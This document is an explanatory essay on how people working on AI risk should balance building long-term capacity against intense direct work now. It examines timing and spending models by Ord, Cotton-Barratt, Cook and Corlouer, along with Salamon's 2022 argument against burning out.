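# Long-term capacity or concentrated effort: how the AI risk community should spend its people and time

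## The choice and its terms

People who work on AI risk, the chance that advanced AI systems cause a catastrophe from which humanity cannot recover, disagree about how to spend their working lives. Some think nobody yet knows which research will help, so they want people to stay healthy, learn widely and build abilities that will be useful whatever the answer turns out to be. Others think powerful AI is close enough, or some projects promising enough, to call for very hard work now, and they accept that some people will burn out. The argument goes back to at least 2014 and affects decisions such as whether to finish a degree, how many hours to work, which projects a research group should staff and how fast a foundation should give its money away.

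Much of the research concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims people intend for it. The main worry is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, and whatever follows it. Safety is broader than alignment. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a mathematical model of how fast philanthropists should spend. Users of the model can define success either as AGI that shares human values or merely as AGI that causes no existential catastrophe. A law that kept a badly aligned system switched off would count as success only under the second definition.

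### Who is choosing

The AI risk community is small. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that it had about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. His estimate for 2022 was 400. He listed organisations and guessed the headcount of each from its team page, LinkedIn and published output. The list includes non-profits such as METR (which tests what AI systems can do), safety teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, university groups, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

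The total is probably an undercount. McAleese put the number of technical safety staff at Google DeepMind at 30, but one reader thought it was more than 40. McAleese's method also misses company employees who work on safety only some of the time. Another reader inferred from McAleese's upward revisions to past years' figures that the present count might be 50 to 100 per cent too low. That inference is shaky, because part of the revision came from a new model that assumes every organisation has been its present size since it opened.

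The community also includes funders, chiefly Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), and training programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with research mentors. Much of the debate about how to work takes place on two public forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The second belongs to the effective altruism movement, which tries to find out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

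### One person with a free year

Suppose an engineer in her twenties has a year's savings and wants to help reduce AI risk. She could work 60 hours a week on a project that tries to understand the internal computations of neural networks. The project is a *research bet*, a sustained commitment of people and money to one approach to alignment before anyone knows whether it works. If her pace uses up her health, savings, breadth or other long-term resources, her work is *concentrated effort*. Long hours alone don't qualify, since some people can keep them up for years without using up much of these resources.

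Or she could work at a steady pace, study, rest, make friends and finish a few projects of her own. This would add to her *general capacity*, the skills, knowledge, health, trust and free attention that stay useful whichever approach to AI safety proves right. The idea comes from *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), an essay by Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning. Salamon's list of such resources includes scientific knowledge, engineering practice, honesty that others can rely on, the ability to form deep friendships, and experience completing almost any kind of project, including films and buildings.

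Some invented figures illustrate her trade-off. On the project, she would work 3,000 hours in a 50-week year. On the steadier plan, she works 40 hours a week and spends half of them studying, which leaves 1,000 hours for direct work, 2,000 fewer than on the project. Suppose that in every later year she does 2,000 hours of direct work on either plan, and that her study makes each of those hours a quarter more productive. She then gains the equivalent of 500 hours a year and makes up the shortfall in four years.

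That sum treats an hour of work in four years' time as worth the same as an hour today. Many people in the field think it is worth less, because there will be more researchers by then or because the important decisions will already have been made. The *labour discount rate* is the yearly rate at which an hour of work on AI risk loses value the later it is done. At 10 per cent, the engineer breaks even in the sixth year. At 20 per cent she never does, because her discounted gains approach 2,000 hours but never reach it.

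*Burnout*, the lasting loss of the ability or will to do the work after prolonged overwork, counts against the project in the same calculation. If the year on the project leaves her unable to work for the whole of the next one, she loses 2,000 hours, which cancels everything she gained by choosing the project. With a discount rate of 20 per cent, the lost year counts as only 1,600 hours. A steep rate therefore makes study look less worthwhile and burnout look less harmful, which is why much of the later argument depends on the rate.

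Two people can agree that burnout is common and mean different things by it. Salamon uses the word for working hard at the expense of one's long-term resources and capacities. In that sense, the engineer starts burning out in the first week she gives up exercise for the project, and people can see it happening. In a narrower sense, nobody knows she has burned out until she can no longer work. Clinical researchers use a stricter definition still.

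The arithmetic leaves out whether the project is worth her time. If it rests on a mistake, 3,000 hours may be worth no more than 1,000, and the sooner she finds out the better. For that she needs *slack*, uncommitted time and attention that let a person notice mistakes and change course. Salamon, in comments under her own essay, recommended slow reflection at least several times a year as a check on any claim that pushes a person into an urgent state of mind.

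### Hours, projects and money

A research director faces a similar choice when she decides whether to put twelve people on one approach or leave some of them free to explore. So does a funder who decides how much to spend this year and how much of that to spend on recruits. The choice therefore arises at three levels: a person's hours, an organisation's projects, and the field's money and recruits. An argument that is sound at one level can be wrong at another.

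Money and time differ most plainly in how they can be saved. A funder who holds money back earns a return on it. Cook and Corlouer assume that money committed to the cause grows by 20 per cent a year at first and by 8.5 per cent in the long run. Hours can't be held back in this way. An engineer who leaves work early saves nothing for later unless she sleeps, learns something or sees a friend, and the return on those is much harder to quantify.

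Cook and Corlouer's second model is closer to her situation. In it, the community has a stock of things that grow, such as skills, people, trust and some kinds of knowledge. It can convert this stock into direct work whose usefulness fades, such as fitting safety methods to current AI systems or asking favours of developers and policymakers. Cook and Corlouer call this *crunching*, which means spending accumulated capacity on direct work now instead of adding to it. A field can crunch without exhausting anyone, for example by moving its teachers into research for two years. Crunching and concentrated effort are harder to distinguish for one person, whose stock is mostly her own health and attention.

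Burnout can also harm the engineer and the field more than it harms her employer. An organisation with many applicants may replace her within months and lose little. She is left with the damage to her health, and the field, which paid to train her, loses the work she would have done in her next job. A director who considers only her own team's output will therefore tolerate more burnout than a funder who considers the whole field should.

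People who share a belief about the deadline can still reach different conclusions about what to do. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research group Forethought, compares how much good a given effort does if AI arrives early or late. For reducing the risk that AI systems seize control, Forethought's researchers think direct work does the most good if the critical period is near the short end of a range from two to ten years, and money if it is near the long end. Their reason is that a field with little time left cannot hire and train people fast enough to use tens of billions of dollars.

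A similar dispute concerns judgement. In *A simple argument for trying less hard* (2026), Elias Schmied argued that people who push very hard towards a goal interpret the evidence in its favour and have less slack to question it. That is dangerous in a field where well-meant work can do harm. A commenter answered that the group's judgement is what counts. Schmied doubted that a group would judge well if none of its members did. A firm that misreads its market eventually fails, he said, but people who try to influence the distant future get no such correction. The commenter then tentatively suggested the analogy of a court, where prosecution and defence are each committed to a conclusion in advance and the better argument can still win. The analogy is weak as it stands, because a court has a judge and the AI risk community has nobody in that role. Schmied called the matter an empirical question.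 He allowed that better arguments gain influence to some extent, but thought that other things, such as a general bias towards action, also affect which ideas gain status. His only evidence was his impression that people in the field say too little about how their work might do harm.

### Two things called capacity

Funders use the word "capacity" differently, to mean recruiting, training and connecting people to work on AI risk. *Field-building* is the clearer name for this. Asya Bergal, who works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, describes its task in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) as increasing the amount of talent that aims to prevent global catastrophes. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. The money goes to university groups, courses, fellowships, conferences, career advice, and writing and video for new audiences.

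Field-builders rely on what Bergal calls the multiplier effect. Someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to take up the work for life almost doubles her own lifetime contribution. Bergal says this depends on how good the persuader's direct work would have been and how easy it is to persuade such friends.

The two kinds of capacity often grow together. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that he entered the field through a year of internships. He said the first was more or less useless for direct impact, but over the year he learned real skills and came to see the work as a career he could have. Bergal says she selected the people she quotes, so Nanda's account is a good illustration but doesn't show what usually happens.

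Recruiting more people can also conflict with keeping them healthy and curious. Salamon described effective altruists burning themselves out in "random ML internships" (ML is machine learning) that they believed they had to do because of AI risk. A recruiter would count such a person as one more entrant to the field, but in Salamon's terms she may be a loss, because she is less healthy and curious than before she was recruited. The multiplier also depends on the friend staying, so a recruit who gives up after two years of a possible forty does a twentieth of the expected work.

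The gap can appear across a whole community. In the discussion under her essay, Salamon recalled what she and others had hoped for in about 2008. By 2022, she wrote, the money available for safety had matched her highest hopes and the number of people who cared was pretty good. She was less satisfied with their breadth. She had pictured people who made films, did varied kinds of science and learned about the world at large while they watched for an opening on AI. A funder who counted only recruits and dollars would not have noticed this shortfall, though the evidence for it is one person's recollection and nobody has measured that breadth.

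### How good the map is, and how much time is left

Whether the engineer should join the project depends mostly on two unknowns from Salamon's essay. The first is the quality of what she calls the *map*, an understanding of which actions would make AI safe. Her example of a good map is that of a person who knows for certain that she will lose her home unless she pays her mortgage. That person can sensibly take a mind-numbing job with overlong hours because she knows exactly what the sacrifice will achieve. Without a map, a person doesn't know what a sacrifice will achieve, if anything.

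The second unknown is when transformative AI will arrive. A person's *timeline* is her probability distribution over that date, though in conversation people usually quote a single year. The rest of the distribution matters for planning. In the shortest case that Cook and Corlouer model, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, so a plan that matures in 2029 would be too late in at least a quarter of cases. People also use different events to define their timelines. Forethought uses the full automation of AI research and development, and calls a timeline short, medium or long according to whether that happens by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

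| | Little time left | Much time left |
|---|---|---|
| Good map | The tasks are known and urgent. Using up health, savings and breadth on them can pay, because there is little later work to lose. | The tasks are known and can wait a little. People can do them at a pace they can sustain and train others to help. |
| Poor map | Intense work may go into the wrong task, and new general capacity may mature too late to use. | There is time to explore, correct mistakes and let skills pay off. The price is delay to whatever would have worked. |

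Few people on either side would dispute the top-left or bottom-right cell of the table. They disagree about which cell describes the world, and about what to do in the bottom-left cell, where each course could fail in an obvious way.

The time left matters mainly in relation to how long a resource takes to produce benefits. Salamon notes that skipping a night's sleep may help someone with a deadline in five hours but will hurt someone with a deadline in a year. A doctorate takes years to produce benefits. For some resources, people disagree about how long this takes. Forethought thinks outreach to students is worth much less if the deadline is 2027, while someone replying under Bergal's essay says that even some university students go from first interest to useful work in under a year.

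People's understanding of the problem can also change, partly through direct work. An engineer who spends six months on a failing approach learns something about the problem, provided she has enough time and attention to spare to notice it. People also differ in how they understand the problem. Salamon allowed that some of the people she saw overworking had a better plan than most, and so a more plausible case for overworking, though she had doubts even about them.

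## 2014 to 2022: models of when to build capacity and when to use it

In July 2014, eight years before Salamon's essay, the philosopher Toby Ord asked in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* when an hour of work on existential risks does the most good. He expected the work to go on for decades. For AI, he relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. The median among the leading AI researchers surveyed was 2050. That left 25 to 35 years before most of the risk, and Ord thought the order in which people did things could greatly change the value of their work.

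### Ord's five considerations

One of his considerations favours waiting. He called it *nearsightedness*, because people see distant threats less clearly than near ones. Someone might spend ten years on making self-improving AI safer and then learn that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. They would have achieved more by doing that work later, when they knew what to work on.

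*Course setting* favours acting early. Suppose a movement is training specialists in one risk when it needs people with general skills. It loses much less if someone notices in the second year than in the tenth.

*Self-improvement* is also best done early. A degree earned at 22 is useful for a whole career, rather than just the ten years left at 55. Ord counted only lasting improvements that need little upkeep, including improvements to organisations, above all those that make them less likely to collapse.

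*Growth* means using labour now to get more labour later, for example by recruiting people who go on to recruit others. Ord thought that one early hour spent this way could well produce a hundred later hours. The return depends heavily on how much time is left. At 20 per cent growth a year, one hour becomes a hundred after about 25 years, the near end of Ord's range, but only six after ten. He expected growth to level off once the movement had reached the people easiest to interest, and he warned that growing too fast could change its values or make it more likely to fall apart.

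The last consideration, *serial depth*, is the length of the chain of steps that people have to take in order. Builders can't start the second storey of a skyscraper before they finish the first. If alignment needs a long series of discoveries, each of which depends on the one before, a thousand researchers who start two years before the deadline may achieve less than fifty who start twenty years before it. This favours early direct research, so Ord's reasons for acting soon don't all support building capacity. He was less certain of serial depth than of the other four considerations. The business examples he knew had timescales of a couple of years at most.

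Ord concluded that people should do more course setting, self-improvement and growth "over the next decade" and leave more of the research on specific risks to the decades after that. He thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. He didn't derive either figure. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was real, win academic attention or keep a young movement from becoming too abstract to survive.

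That decade ended in July 2024. On Ord's schedule, the balance should by now have shifted somewhat towards direct research. But the schedule depended on a forecast, so anyone who came to expect AI sooner had a reason to switch sooner. Ord has since argued for planning for a broad range of AI arrival dates.

### The case for preparing for early arrival

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt accepted most of Ord's account but added a reason to do more direct research right away. Only the people already working on the problem can do anything if AI comes early, whereas many others will have a chance to prepare if it comes late.

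His argument depends on diminishing returns. He argued that when nobody knows whether a problem needs ten researcher-years or ten thousand, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 then adds about as much to that chance as going from 1,000 to 2,000. An extra year of work is therefore worth more on the problem that will receive less work in total.

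Cotton-Barratt compared AI that arrives "soon", within 20 years, with AI that arrives "later", 20 to 70 years away. He wrote the relative value of an extra unit of direct work as a product of three ratios:

value(soon) / value(later) = p(soon)/p(later) × n(soon)/n(later) × r(later)/r(soon)

Here p is the probability of each case and r is the total work that people will do on it before the deadline. The n terms measure how relevant present work will turn out to be, which is Ord's nearsightedness. Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these guesses, direct work on early arrival was about three times as valuable, even though his colleagues thought early arrival only about a fifth as likely.

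He then built a second model in which work attracts more work. If the total effort on a problem grows exponentially, someone who raises it by 1 per cent today leaves it 1 per cent higher at the deadline, whenever that is. The comparison therefore depends on how much work each problem has already received, not on how much it will receive in future. His colleagues' median guess was that the later problem had received three times as much, which makes work on early arrival 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as valuable as work on late arrival. Cotton-Barratt thought unbroken exponential growth was unrealistic and expected the truth to lie between the two models.

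Each ratio came from the estimates of five to eight people, who disagreed widely. Their guesses for how much more total work the later problem would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times. Cotton-Barratt noted that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the answer. He could defend only a weaker claim, that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude, so a very good opportunity in one is usually better than an average opportunity in the other. He also suspected that people neglect early arrival because they hate to look silly, since someone who spends twenty years preparing for it will probably look as if she wasted them. Forethought has since questioned how much this neglect proves.

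Others studied movement growth separately. *How valuable is movement growth?* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2015) models how many people know of a movement and how inclined they are towards it. *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements* (Nuño Sempere, 2020) studies how a movement should allocate its resources.

### A funder's spending schedule

In October 2022 Cook and Corlouer built most of these considerations into one model and replaced the two periods with a full timeline. They imagined a single funder who controls all the money for AI risk and wants to maximise

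U = ∫ Q(t) · p(t) · exp(−d·t) dt

For each possible date t, the funder multiplies p(t), the probability that AGI arrives then, by Q(t), the chance that it goes well if it arrives then. She discounts the product by d, which Cook and Corlouer set at 2 per cent a year to allow for other catastrophes, and adds up the discounted values for all dates.

The model follows three stocks: money, research and influence. Money grows until the funder spends it. Research consists of technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI systems. Influence is the funder's degree of control over how developers build AGI, whether through laws or personal connections. Every year the funder decides how much to spend on research and on influence, and how much to save. Research loses about 3 per cent of its value a year, and influence loses half its value every 2.8 years.

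Returns diminish quickly, so a funder gets more by spreading money over several years than by spending it in a burst. Doubling a year's spending on research produces only 1.23 times as much research, and doubling spending on influence produces only 1.15 times as much influence. Influence also becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a dollar bought 60 per cent as much influence in 2022 as in 2015 and would eventually buy a fiftieth as much.

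Research and influence together make up preparedness, and Q rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation raises Q most in the middle of the curve and little at either end. For the timeline, the user supplies two points, such as a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and 75 per cent by 2060. The program fits a log-normal distribution to them, in which the probability per year peaks early and then falls slowly.

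Cook and Corlouer ran nine cases. If AGI arrived immediately, the probability of it going well would be 25 per cent in the easy cases, 10 per cent in the medium cases and 4 per cent in the hard cases. The table gives the average share of capital that the funder should spend each year in the 2020s. The figure in brackets is the gain in U over spending 4 per cent a year for ever.

| | Even odds of AGI by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
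|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (gain 38%) | 18% (gain 18%) | 15% (gain 12%) |
| Medium | 30% (gain 39%) | 12% (gain 15%) | 10% (gain 12%) |
| Hard | 35% (gain 12%) | 8% (gain 6%) | 5% (gain 2%) |

They concluded that funders should spend at least 5 per cent of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35 per cent. They estimated that actual spending was at most 3 per cent. In their summary, they claim a gain of 15 to 50 per cent over the community's spending rate, which is more than these nine cases support. The gain is usually 5 to 15 per cent when compared with a funder who spends exactly what her capital earns. In their standard case the discounted chance of success is about 0.32, so a 15 per cent gain is roughly four percentage points.

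In the table, a harder problem calls for faster spending if the timeline is 2030, but slower spending if it is 2050. With the longer timeline, a funder near the bottom of the S-curve does better to save until she can afford to reach the steep part. With only eight years left, she has no time to save. The model also bears on Ord's idea of serial depth. When Cook and Corlouer assumed that research gets harder to speed up as it accumulates, the best spending rate rose, as Ord would have expected. However, they found this surprising and left the explanation for later work, and the rate also rose when they assumed the opposite.

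These numbers deserve little weight. The model has around 40 free parameters, and Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". When he let nearly all of them vary at random, the best fixed rate was only 4 to 6 per cent a year. One reader objected that a funder who controls part of the money has to consider how others will react, which makes this a problem in game theory. The same reader found errors that he thought large enough to make the figures unreliable. One error makes the value of last-minute spending depend on the unit of money, but it doesn't affect the nine cases, which assume no such spending. Another reader suspected that spending so fast would hurt the movement's reputation, an effect the model leaves out.

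An earlier and simpler model by Michael Dickens supports the direction of this result but not its size. His funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research. If she has paid for enough research when AGI arrives, she can spend the remaining money on other good things. Otherwise, everyone dies. With a median AGI date of 2050, the best spending rate peaks at 3 per cent a year. With a median ten years away, it is 5 per cent a year for the first decade, and no case he reported went higher. Dickens first tried assuming that leftover money was worthless, as Cook and Corlouer do, and got much higher spending rates. So much of the gap between 5 and 35 per cent probably comes from different assumptions about the value of money after AGI, which have little to do with safety research.

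### Investing in capacity or crunching

In Cook and Corlouer's second model, a community, team or person has a stock K of capacity and decides how fast to crunch. Capacity changes according to

dK/dt = r(t)·K − x

where r is its growth rate and x is the rate of crunching. Crunching produces a stock C of direct work:

dC/dt = c(t)·x^η − λ·C

The exponent η is 0.3, so doubling the rate of crunching produces only 1.23 times as much direct work. The factor c falls as competition makes direct work more expensive. The last term represents fading. Cook and Corlouer set λ at 0.5 a year, which leaves 61 per cent of a piece of work useful after one year and 37 per cent after two. The chance of success is another S-curve,

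Q = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ·(C − σ)))

where κ sets how steep the curve is and σ how much direct work gives an even chance. The aim is to maximise the same U as before. An optional term allows for a reliable warning shortly before AGI, after which the team can quickly turn part of its remaining capacity into direct work. That is a reason to keep some in reserve.

With a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2040 or 2050, the best plan uses very little capacity at first, up to about 3 per cent a year. With a 50 per cent chance by 2030, it uses 5 to 10 per cent a year. In every case, maximum crunching begins after the most likely arrival date. One reader found this so counterintuitive that he wondered whether it refuted the model.

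To see where the result comes from, suppose a team has 100 units of capacity, and whatever it doesn't use grows by 25 per cent a year. Direct work helps only if AGI arrives in the year the team does it, and returns diminish as in Cook and Corlouer's model.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives | One unit saved since year 1 becomes | Chance × units | Best plan: units to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 10 |
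| 2 | 20% | 1.25 | 0.25 | 39 |
| 3 | 18% | 1.56 | 0.28 | 46 |
| 4 | 12% | 1.95 | 0.23 | 35 |
| 5 | 8% | 2.44 | 0.20 | 27 |

AGI is most likely to arrive in year 2. But if the team saves a unit of capacity until year 3, the unit grows by a quarter, and the chance that AGI arrives while the unit is in use falls by only a tenth. Waiting is worthwhile as long as capacity grows faster than the chance of arrival falls. At the peak of any timeline, that chance is momentarily flat, so the heaviest crunching comes after the peak. If unused capacity grew by only 5 per cent a year, the team should crunch hardest in year 2.

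The results in this case also depend heavily on diminishing returns. A team that uses a steady 30 units a year comes within 3 per cent of the best plan, while one that saves everything for a single effort in year 2 achieves less than half as much as the best plan. This comparison no longer holds if a sprint has increasing returns, perhaps because twelve people in one room can solve problems they couldn't solve separately.

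The reader's objection is somewhat weaker once we put a date on "most likely". A log-normal curve peaks well before its median. With even odds by 2030 and a 75 per cent chance by 2040, the single most likely year is about 2024, so it isn't strange for someone with that timeline to do her hardest work after 2024.

The growth rate is harder to defend. Cook and Corlouer assume capacity grows by 40 per cent a year at first and 20 per cent in the long run. On their shortest timeline, the chance of arrival never falls by more than about 14 per cent a year. Delay therefore keeps looking attractive until competition makes direct work too expensive or the S-curve flattens. Dickens got a similar result when someone asked him to apply his model to labour. With a 20 per cent return on capacity-building, a median date of 2050 and 1 per cent of the necessary labour already available, the best plan was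 to only build capacity until 2050. He wasn't sure he had modelled labour correctly.

Growth of 20 per cent a year may describe a young movement that is attracting money and recruits, but few individuals improve that fast for long. A single plan for the whole community hides the differences between them. A student in her first year of research might improve by 20 per cent a year, which under the model is a good reason to keep learning. A researcher with fifteen years' experience might improve by 5 per cent a year, and under the same equations she should crunch hardest close to the most likely date.

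### What a wrong date costs

In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (December 2022), Tristan Cook used both models to work out how much people lose by planning for the wrong date. He compared a short timeline, with a median of 2027, and a medium one, with a median of 2039. According to his summary, a funder who moves from near certainty in the medium timeline to near certainty in the short one, and changes her spending to match, gains 40 per cent, while one who moves the other way gains 20 per cent.

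Cook's worked examples show the opposite, with a gain of 20 per cent from correcting a medium timeline to a short one and 35 per cent from correcting a short one to a medium one. His discussion agrees with the examples, as he says that the largest gains go to people who are wrongly confident of short timelines. He probably swapped the two figures in the summary. If so, people lose more by wrongly expecting AI soon than by wrongly expecting it later.

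The imbalance is larger in the capacity model. These are the discounted chances of success that he gives for it:

| | If the short timeline is right | If the medium timeline is right |
|---|---|---|
| Plan made for the short timeline | 0.134 | 0.148 |
| Plan made for the medium timeline | 0.113 | 0.217 |

A team that wrongly concentrates its effort on 2027 loses about a third of what it could have achieved, because it has used up capacity that would have kept growing. A team that wrongly plans for 2039 loses about a sixth. A team that must choose one of these two plans should choose the short one only if it is at least 77 per cent confident in the short timeline. For money, the same calculation gives 56 per cent. A mixed plan would do better than either, and Cook's inputs are guesses, so the thresholds are rough. Even so, they are a reason to avoid the common shortcut of planning for whichever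 date seems more likely.

Cook found that a modest change in confidence in the short timeline, such as from 40 to 60 per cent, should barely alter a person's plans. He also thought the community was spending and crunching too little even for the medium timeline, so doing more of both made sense on either timeline. He pointed out that much crunch-like activity also builds capacity. A year on a hard project can teach a person what she will need later, but the equations treat all direct work as capacity used up.

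### Buying safety at a known rate

All the models from 2015 on assume that work improves safety at a rate the planner can estimate. In Cook and Corlouer's equations, an extra unit of crunching always produces some useful direct work, and direct work always raises the chance of success. When Cook varied the parameters at random, he changed how much each dollar achieved, but it always achieved something. No setting describes a team that works for three years on an approach that was never going to help, or work that does harm, although Cook and Corlouer mention that large spending on AI risk might draw attention to AI and speed up its development.

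Ord and Cotton-Barratt's idea of nearsightedness came closer to the difficulty. Cotton-Barratt represented it as a multiplier that gives less weight to work on a badly understood problem. A planner can use the multiplier only if she can estimate it roughly, but his colleagues' guesses for the ratio ran from 0.5 to 3, so they disagreed even on which case they understood better.

In their capacity model, Cook and Corlouer assume that a community learns what to do while it holds back from crunching. They include knowledge of priorities and general understanding of AI risk among the things that grow during that time, at the same 20 to 40 per cent a year as skills and connections. If understanding grows mainly through direct work, or doesn't grow at all, the best schedule could be quite different, and it can't be calculated from these equations.

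## July 2022: the argument from not knowing what makes AI safe

Anna Salamon's *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?*, published on LessWrong on 18 July 2022, is based on her doubt that anyone could estimate how much good an hour of safety work does. The models of timing require such an estimate.

Many of her readers were already alarmed about AI. Ruby, who picked the essay for LessWrong's curated list, commented that over the previous six months people had come to believe that powerful AI would arrive soon and very probably be bad. Many now felt they suddenly had to do something. Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment research group, read the essay as a reaction to that mood and to some gloomy posts by the institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky.

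Salamon replied that she hadn't been consciously responding to any of this. For five years or more she had been bothered by how few effective altruists had serious hobbies, and by how many told her they could no longer enjoy doing nothing with friends on a Saturday. Some had tried setting whole days aside for it, so she didn't think lack of time was the problem.

### The argument step by step

Salamon described the essay as a mixture of straightforward reasoning and personal opinions that were hard to justify. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

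1. People can get more done on a narrow task for a while if they skip sleep, meals, exercise and leisure, run up debts or call in favours. All of these use up longer-term resources.
2. Whether the trade makes sense depends on the time-scale. The shorter the emergency, the more of normal life a person can sensibly suspend.
3. It also depends on how well she knows what to do. If her map is inaccurate, her general capacity is more likely to help than whatever she would get by sacrificing it, even when time is short.
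4. The period of greatest AI risk could be a couple of years away or more than thirty.
5. The maps people have of how to make AI safe are inaccurate.
6. The community therefore has its best chance if it cultivates durable, general capacities and its members mostly avoid burning themselves out.

Salamon wrote that her conclusion was "hinging more on believing we have poor maps" than on her beliefs about timing. She thought most people burning themselves out on a particular path might contribute at least as much by building general capacities, even with only five years left. If she is right, a short timeline alone does not justify working to exhaustion.

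She offered little evidence that the maps are poor beyond her own impression, and someone who already thought a research programme was promising would find nothing in the essay to change their mind. A commenter, Shmi, supplied part of the argument. Shmi wrote that nobody knew how much work AI safety would take or whether it was achievable, and that nobody could even estimate how much work it would take to find out. People in that position are running a marathon of unknown length and have to pace themselves.

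Salamon also hedged the step from poor maps to general capacity, saying only that capacity is "perhaps" more likely to help. It may be more likely to help because skills such as writing good software or telling when a colleague is wrong are useful on many paths, while a month of overtime on one project is useful mainly on that path. But a general skill may be only slightly useful on each path.

### What she wanted people to build

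Salamon listed scientific knowledge, engineering skill and practice at finishing projects, along with several resources that don't appear on a CV. One was trust in one another's words, built by watching one another get things right and wrong in many fields. Another was integrity, meaning the ability to reason, tell the truth and do what matters despite pain or fear. She also listed practice at accomplishing things in groups, an understanding of the wider culture, and what she called spiritual health, which includes being able to love, laugh, hope and let go of rationalisations.

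Salamon also lists time, because she would prefer AI and chip manufacture to be less advanced than they might otherwise be. She includes all kinds of machine-learning skill as well, but notes that gaining time and building skill conflict to some extent, presumably because people with such skills can use them to speed up AI.

She still wanted people to follow advances in AI and to do the obvious work and alignment experiments, if anyone knew what those were and could do them without burning out. A brief sprint before a real deadline is consistent with what she said about time-scales. She was also pleased to see people push their limits on work that excited them, though she admitted that this can blur into burning out.

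The exemption for exciting work is large, since the engineer who spends 60 hours a week studying neural networks may well be excited by it. Salamon suggested a way to tell whether such work is wearing someone out. It relies on the idea that alarm about AI might make people drop pointless habits and obligations, as a brush with death sometimes does. If it has done so for the engineer, she will be looking after her home, exercising, reading and facing up to small conflicts more than most people do. If she lives on stimulants, has no time for textbooks and can't take an interest in anything new, she is working at the expense of what she can do later. The test doesn't show whether the project is any good.

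Salamon's organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), later returned to teaching general skills. In September 2025 it announced two pilots of its main workshop after about five years of what it called hibernation.

### How much depends on time

To test the argument, suppose an hour of work on one path is worth 1 if the path is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the probability that the path is right is p, the hour's expected value is p.

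An hour spent on general capacity keeps only a share c of that value, since skills that suit every path suit each one less well. But it keeps that share whichever path proves right, as long as people recognise the right path in time to use what they have built. If the probability of this is s, the hour is worth c × s, and capacity wins when

c × s > p

Suppose p is 0.1 and c is 0.3 for the engineer. If s is 0.8, an hour of capacity-building is worth 0.24, more than twice the 0.1 from an hour on the project. If s is 0.2, an hour of capacity-building is worth 0.06, so she should work on the project. The two are worth the same when s is one third.

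The deadline affects s. Suppose the field has a 20 per cent chance each year of recognising the right path, and then needs two years to act on it. If AI arrives in nine years, people have seven years to find the path, and s is 0.79. If AI arrives in three years, they have one year, and s is 0.2. The engineer's best choice switches when the deadline is a little under four years away. Time therefore matters more than Salamon allows. Her claim holds for a five-year deadline, when capacity is worth 0.15 and the project 0.1, but fails for a three-year deadline, even though the map is just as poor.

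However, if the engineer thinks three years and nine years equally likely, s averages about 0.5 and capacity is again worth 0.15. The project becomes the better choice only if she is fairly confident that the deadline is close. Salamon thought the greatest danger might be two years off or more than thirty, and these numbers support her conclusion for someone that unsure.

The map matters as well. The table gives the value of s at which capacity and direct work are equally good.

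| Chance that the path is right (p) | If c = 0.1 | If c = 0.3 | If c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | never | 0.67 | 0.40 |

When p is 0.02 and c is 0.3, building capacity is the better choice even if the chance of recognising the right path in time is only one in ten. Salamon meant this when she said that poor maps matter more than dates. With a bad enough map, the project is so unlikely to succeed that even a small chance of using general skills later is worth more.

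But a map can be poor in two ways. The field may have ten plausible paths and expect to learn soon which one works, in which case p is low and s is high. Or nobody may have thought of the right path, and then s is low too. If the yearly chance of recognising the path is 5 per cent instead of 20, s is only 0.30 with nine years to go, and capacity is worth 0.09, slightly less than the project. But p would probably be lower as well, which would favour capacity again. Salamon's argument is strongest if the map is poor now but likely to improve, and she didn't say why it should improve.

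### Learning by trying

Someone has to find out which approaches make AI safe, and people may learn this mainly by trying them. One engineer can leave that work to others, but if everyone in the field built general capacity and waited, s might stay close to zero.

Trying a path also teaches skills. If an hour on the project builds half as much of the engineer's general capacity as an hour spent building it directly, that adds 0.12 to the project's 0.1 when s is 0.8. The total of 0.22 is almost as much as the 0.24 she would get from building capacity alone, and it excludes anything the field learns from her results.

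Salamon could accept most of this. She wanted people to do the obvious experiments, and she said a good response to alarm might include trying research "that might yield fresh insights" instead of research that feels predictable. Her complaint was about exhaustion. If the engineer is too tired to learn from her work, she loses the extra 0.12, and the field may not learn much either. The objection is a good reply to anyone who wants to wait for a better understanding of the problem, but it doesn't justify working to exhaustion.

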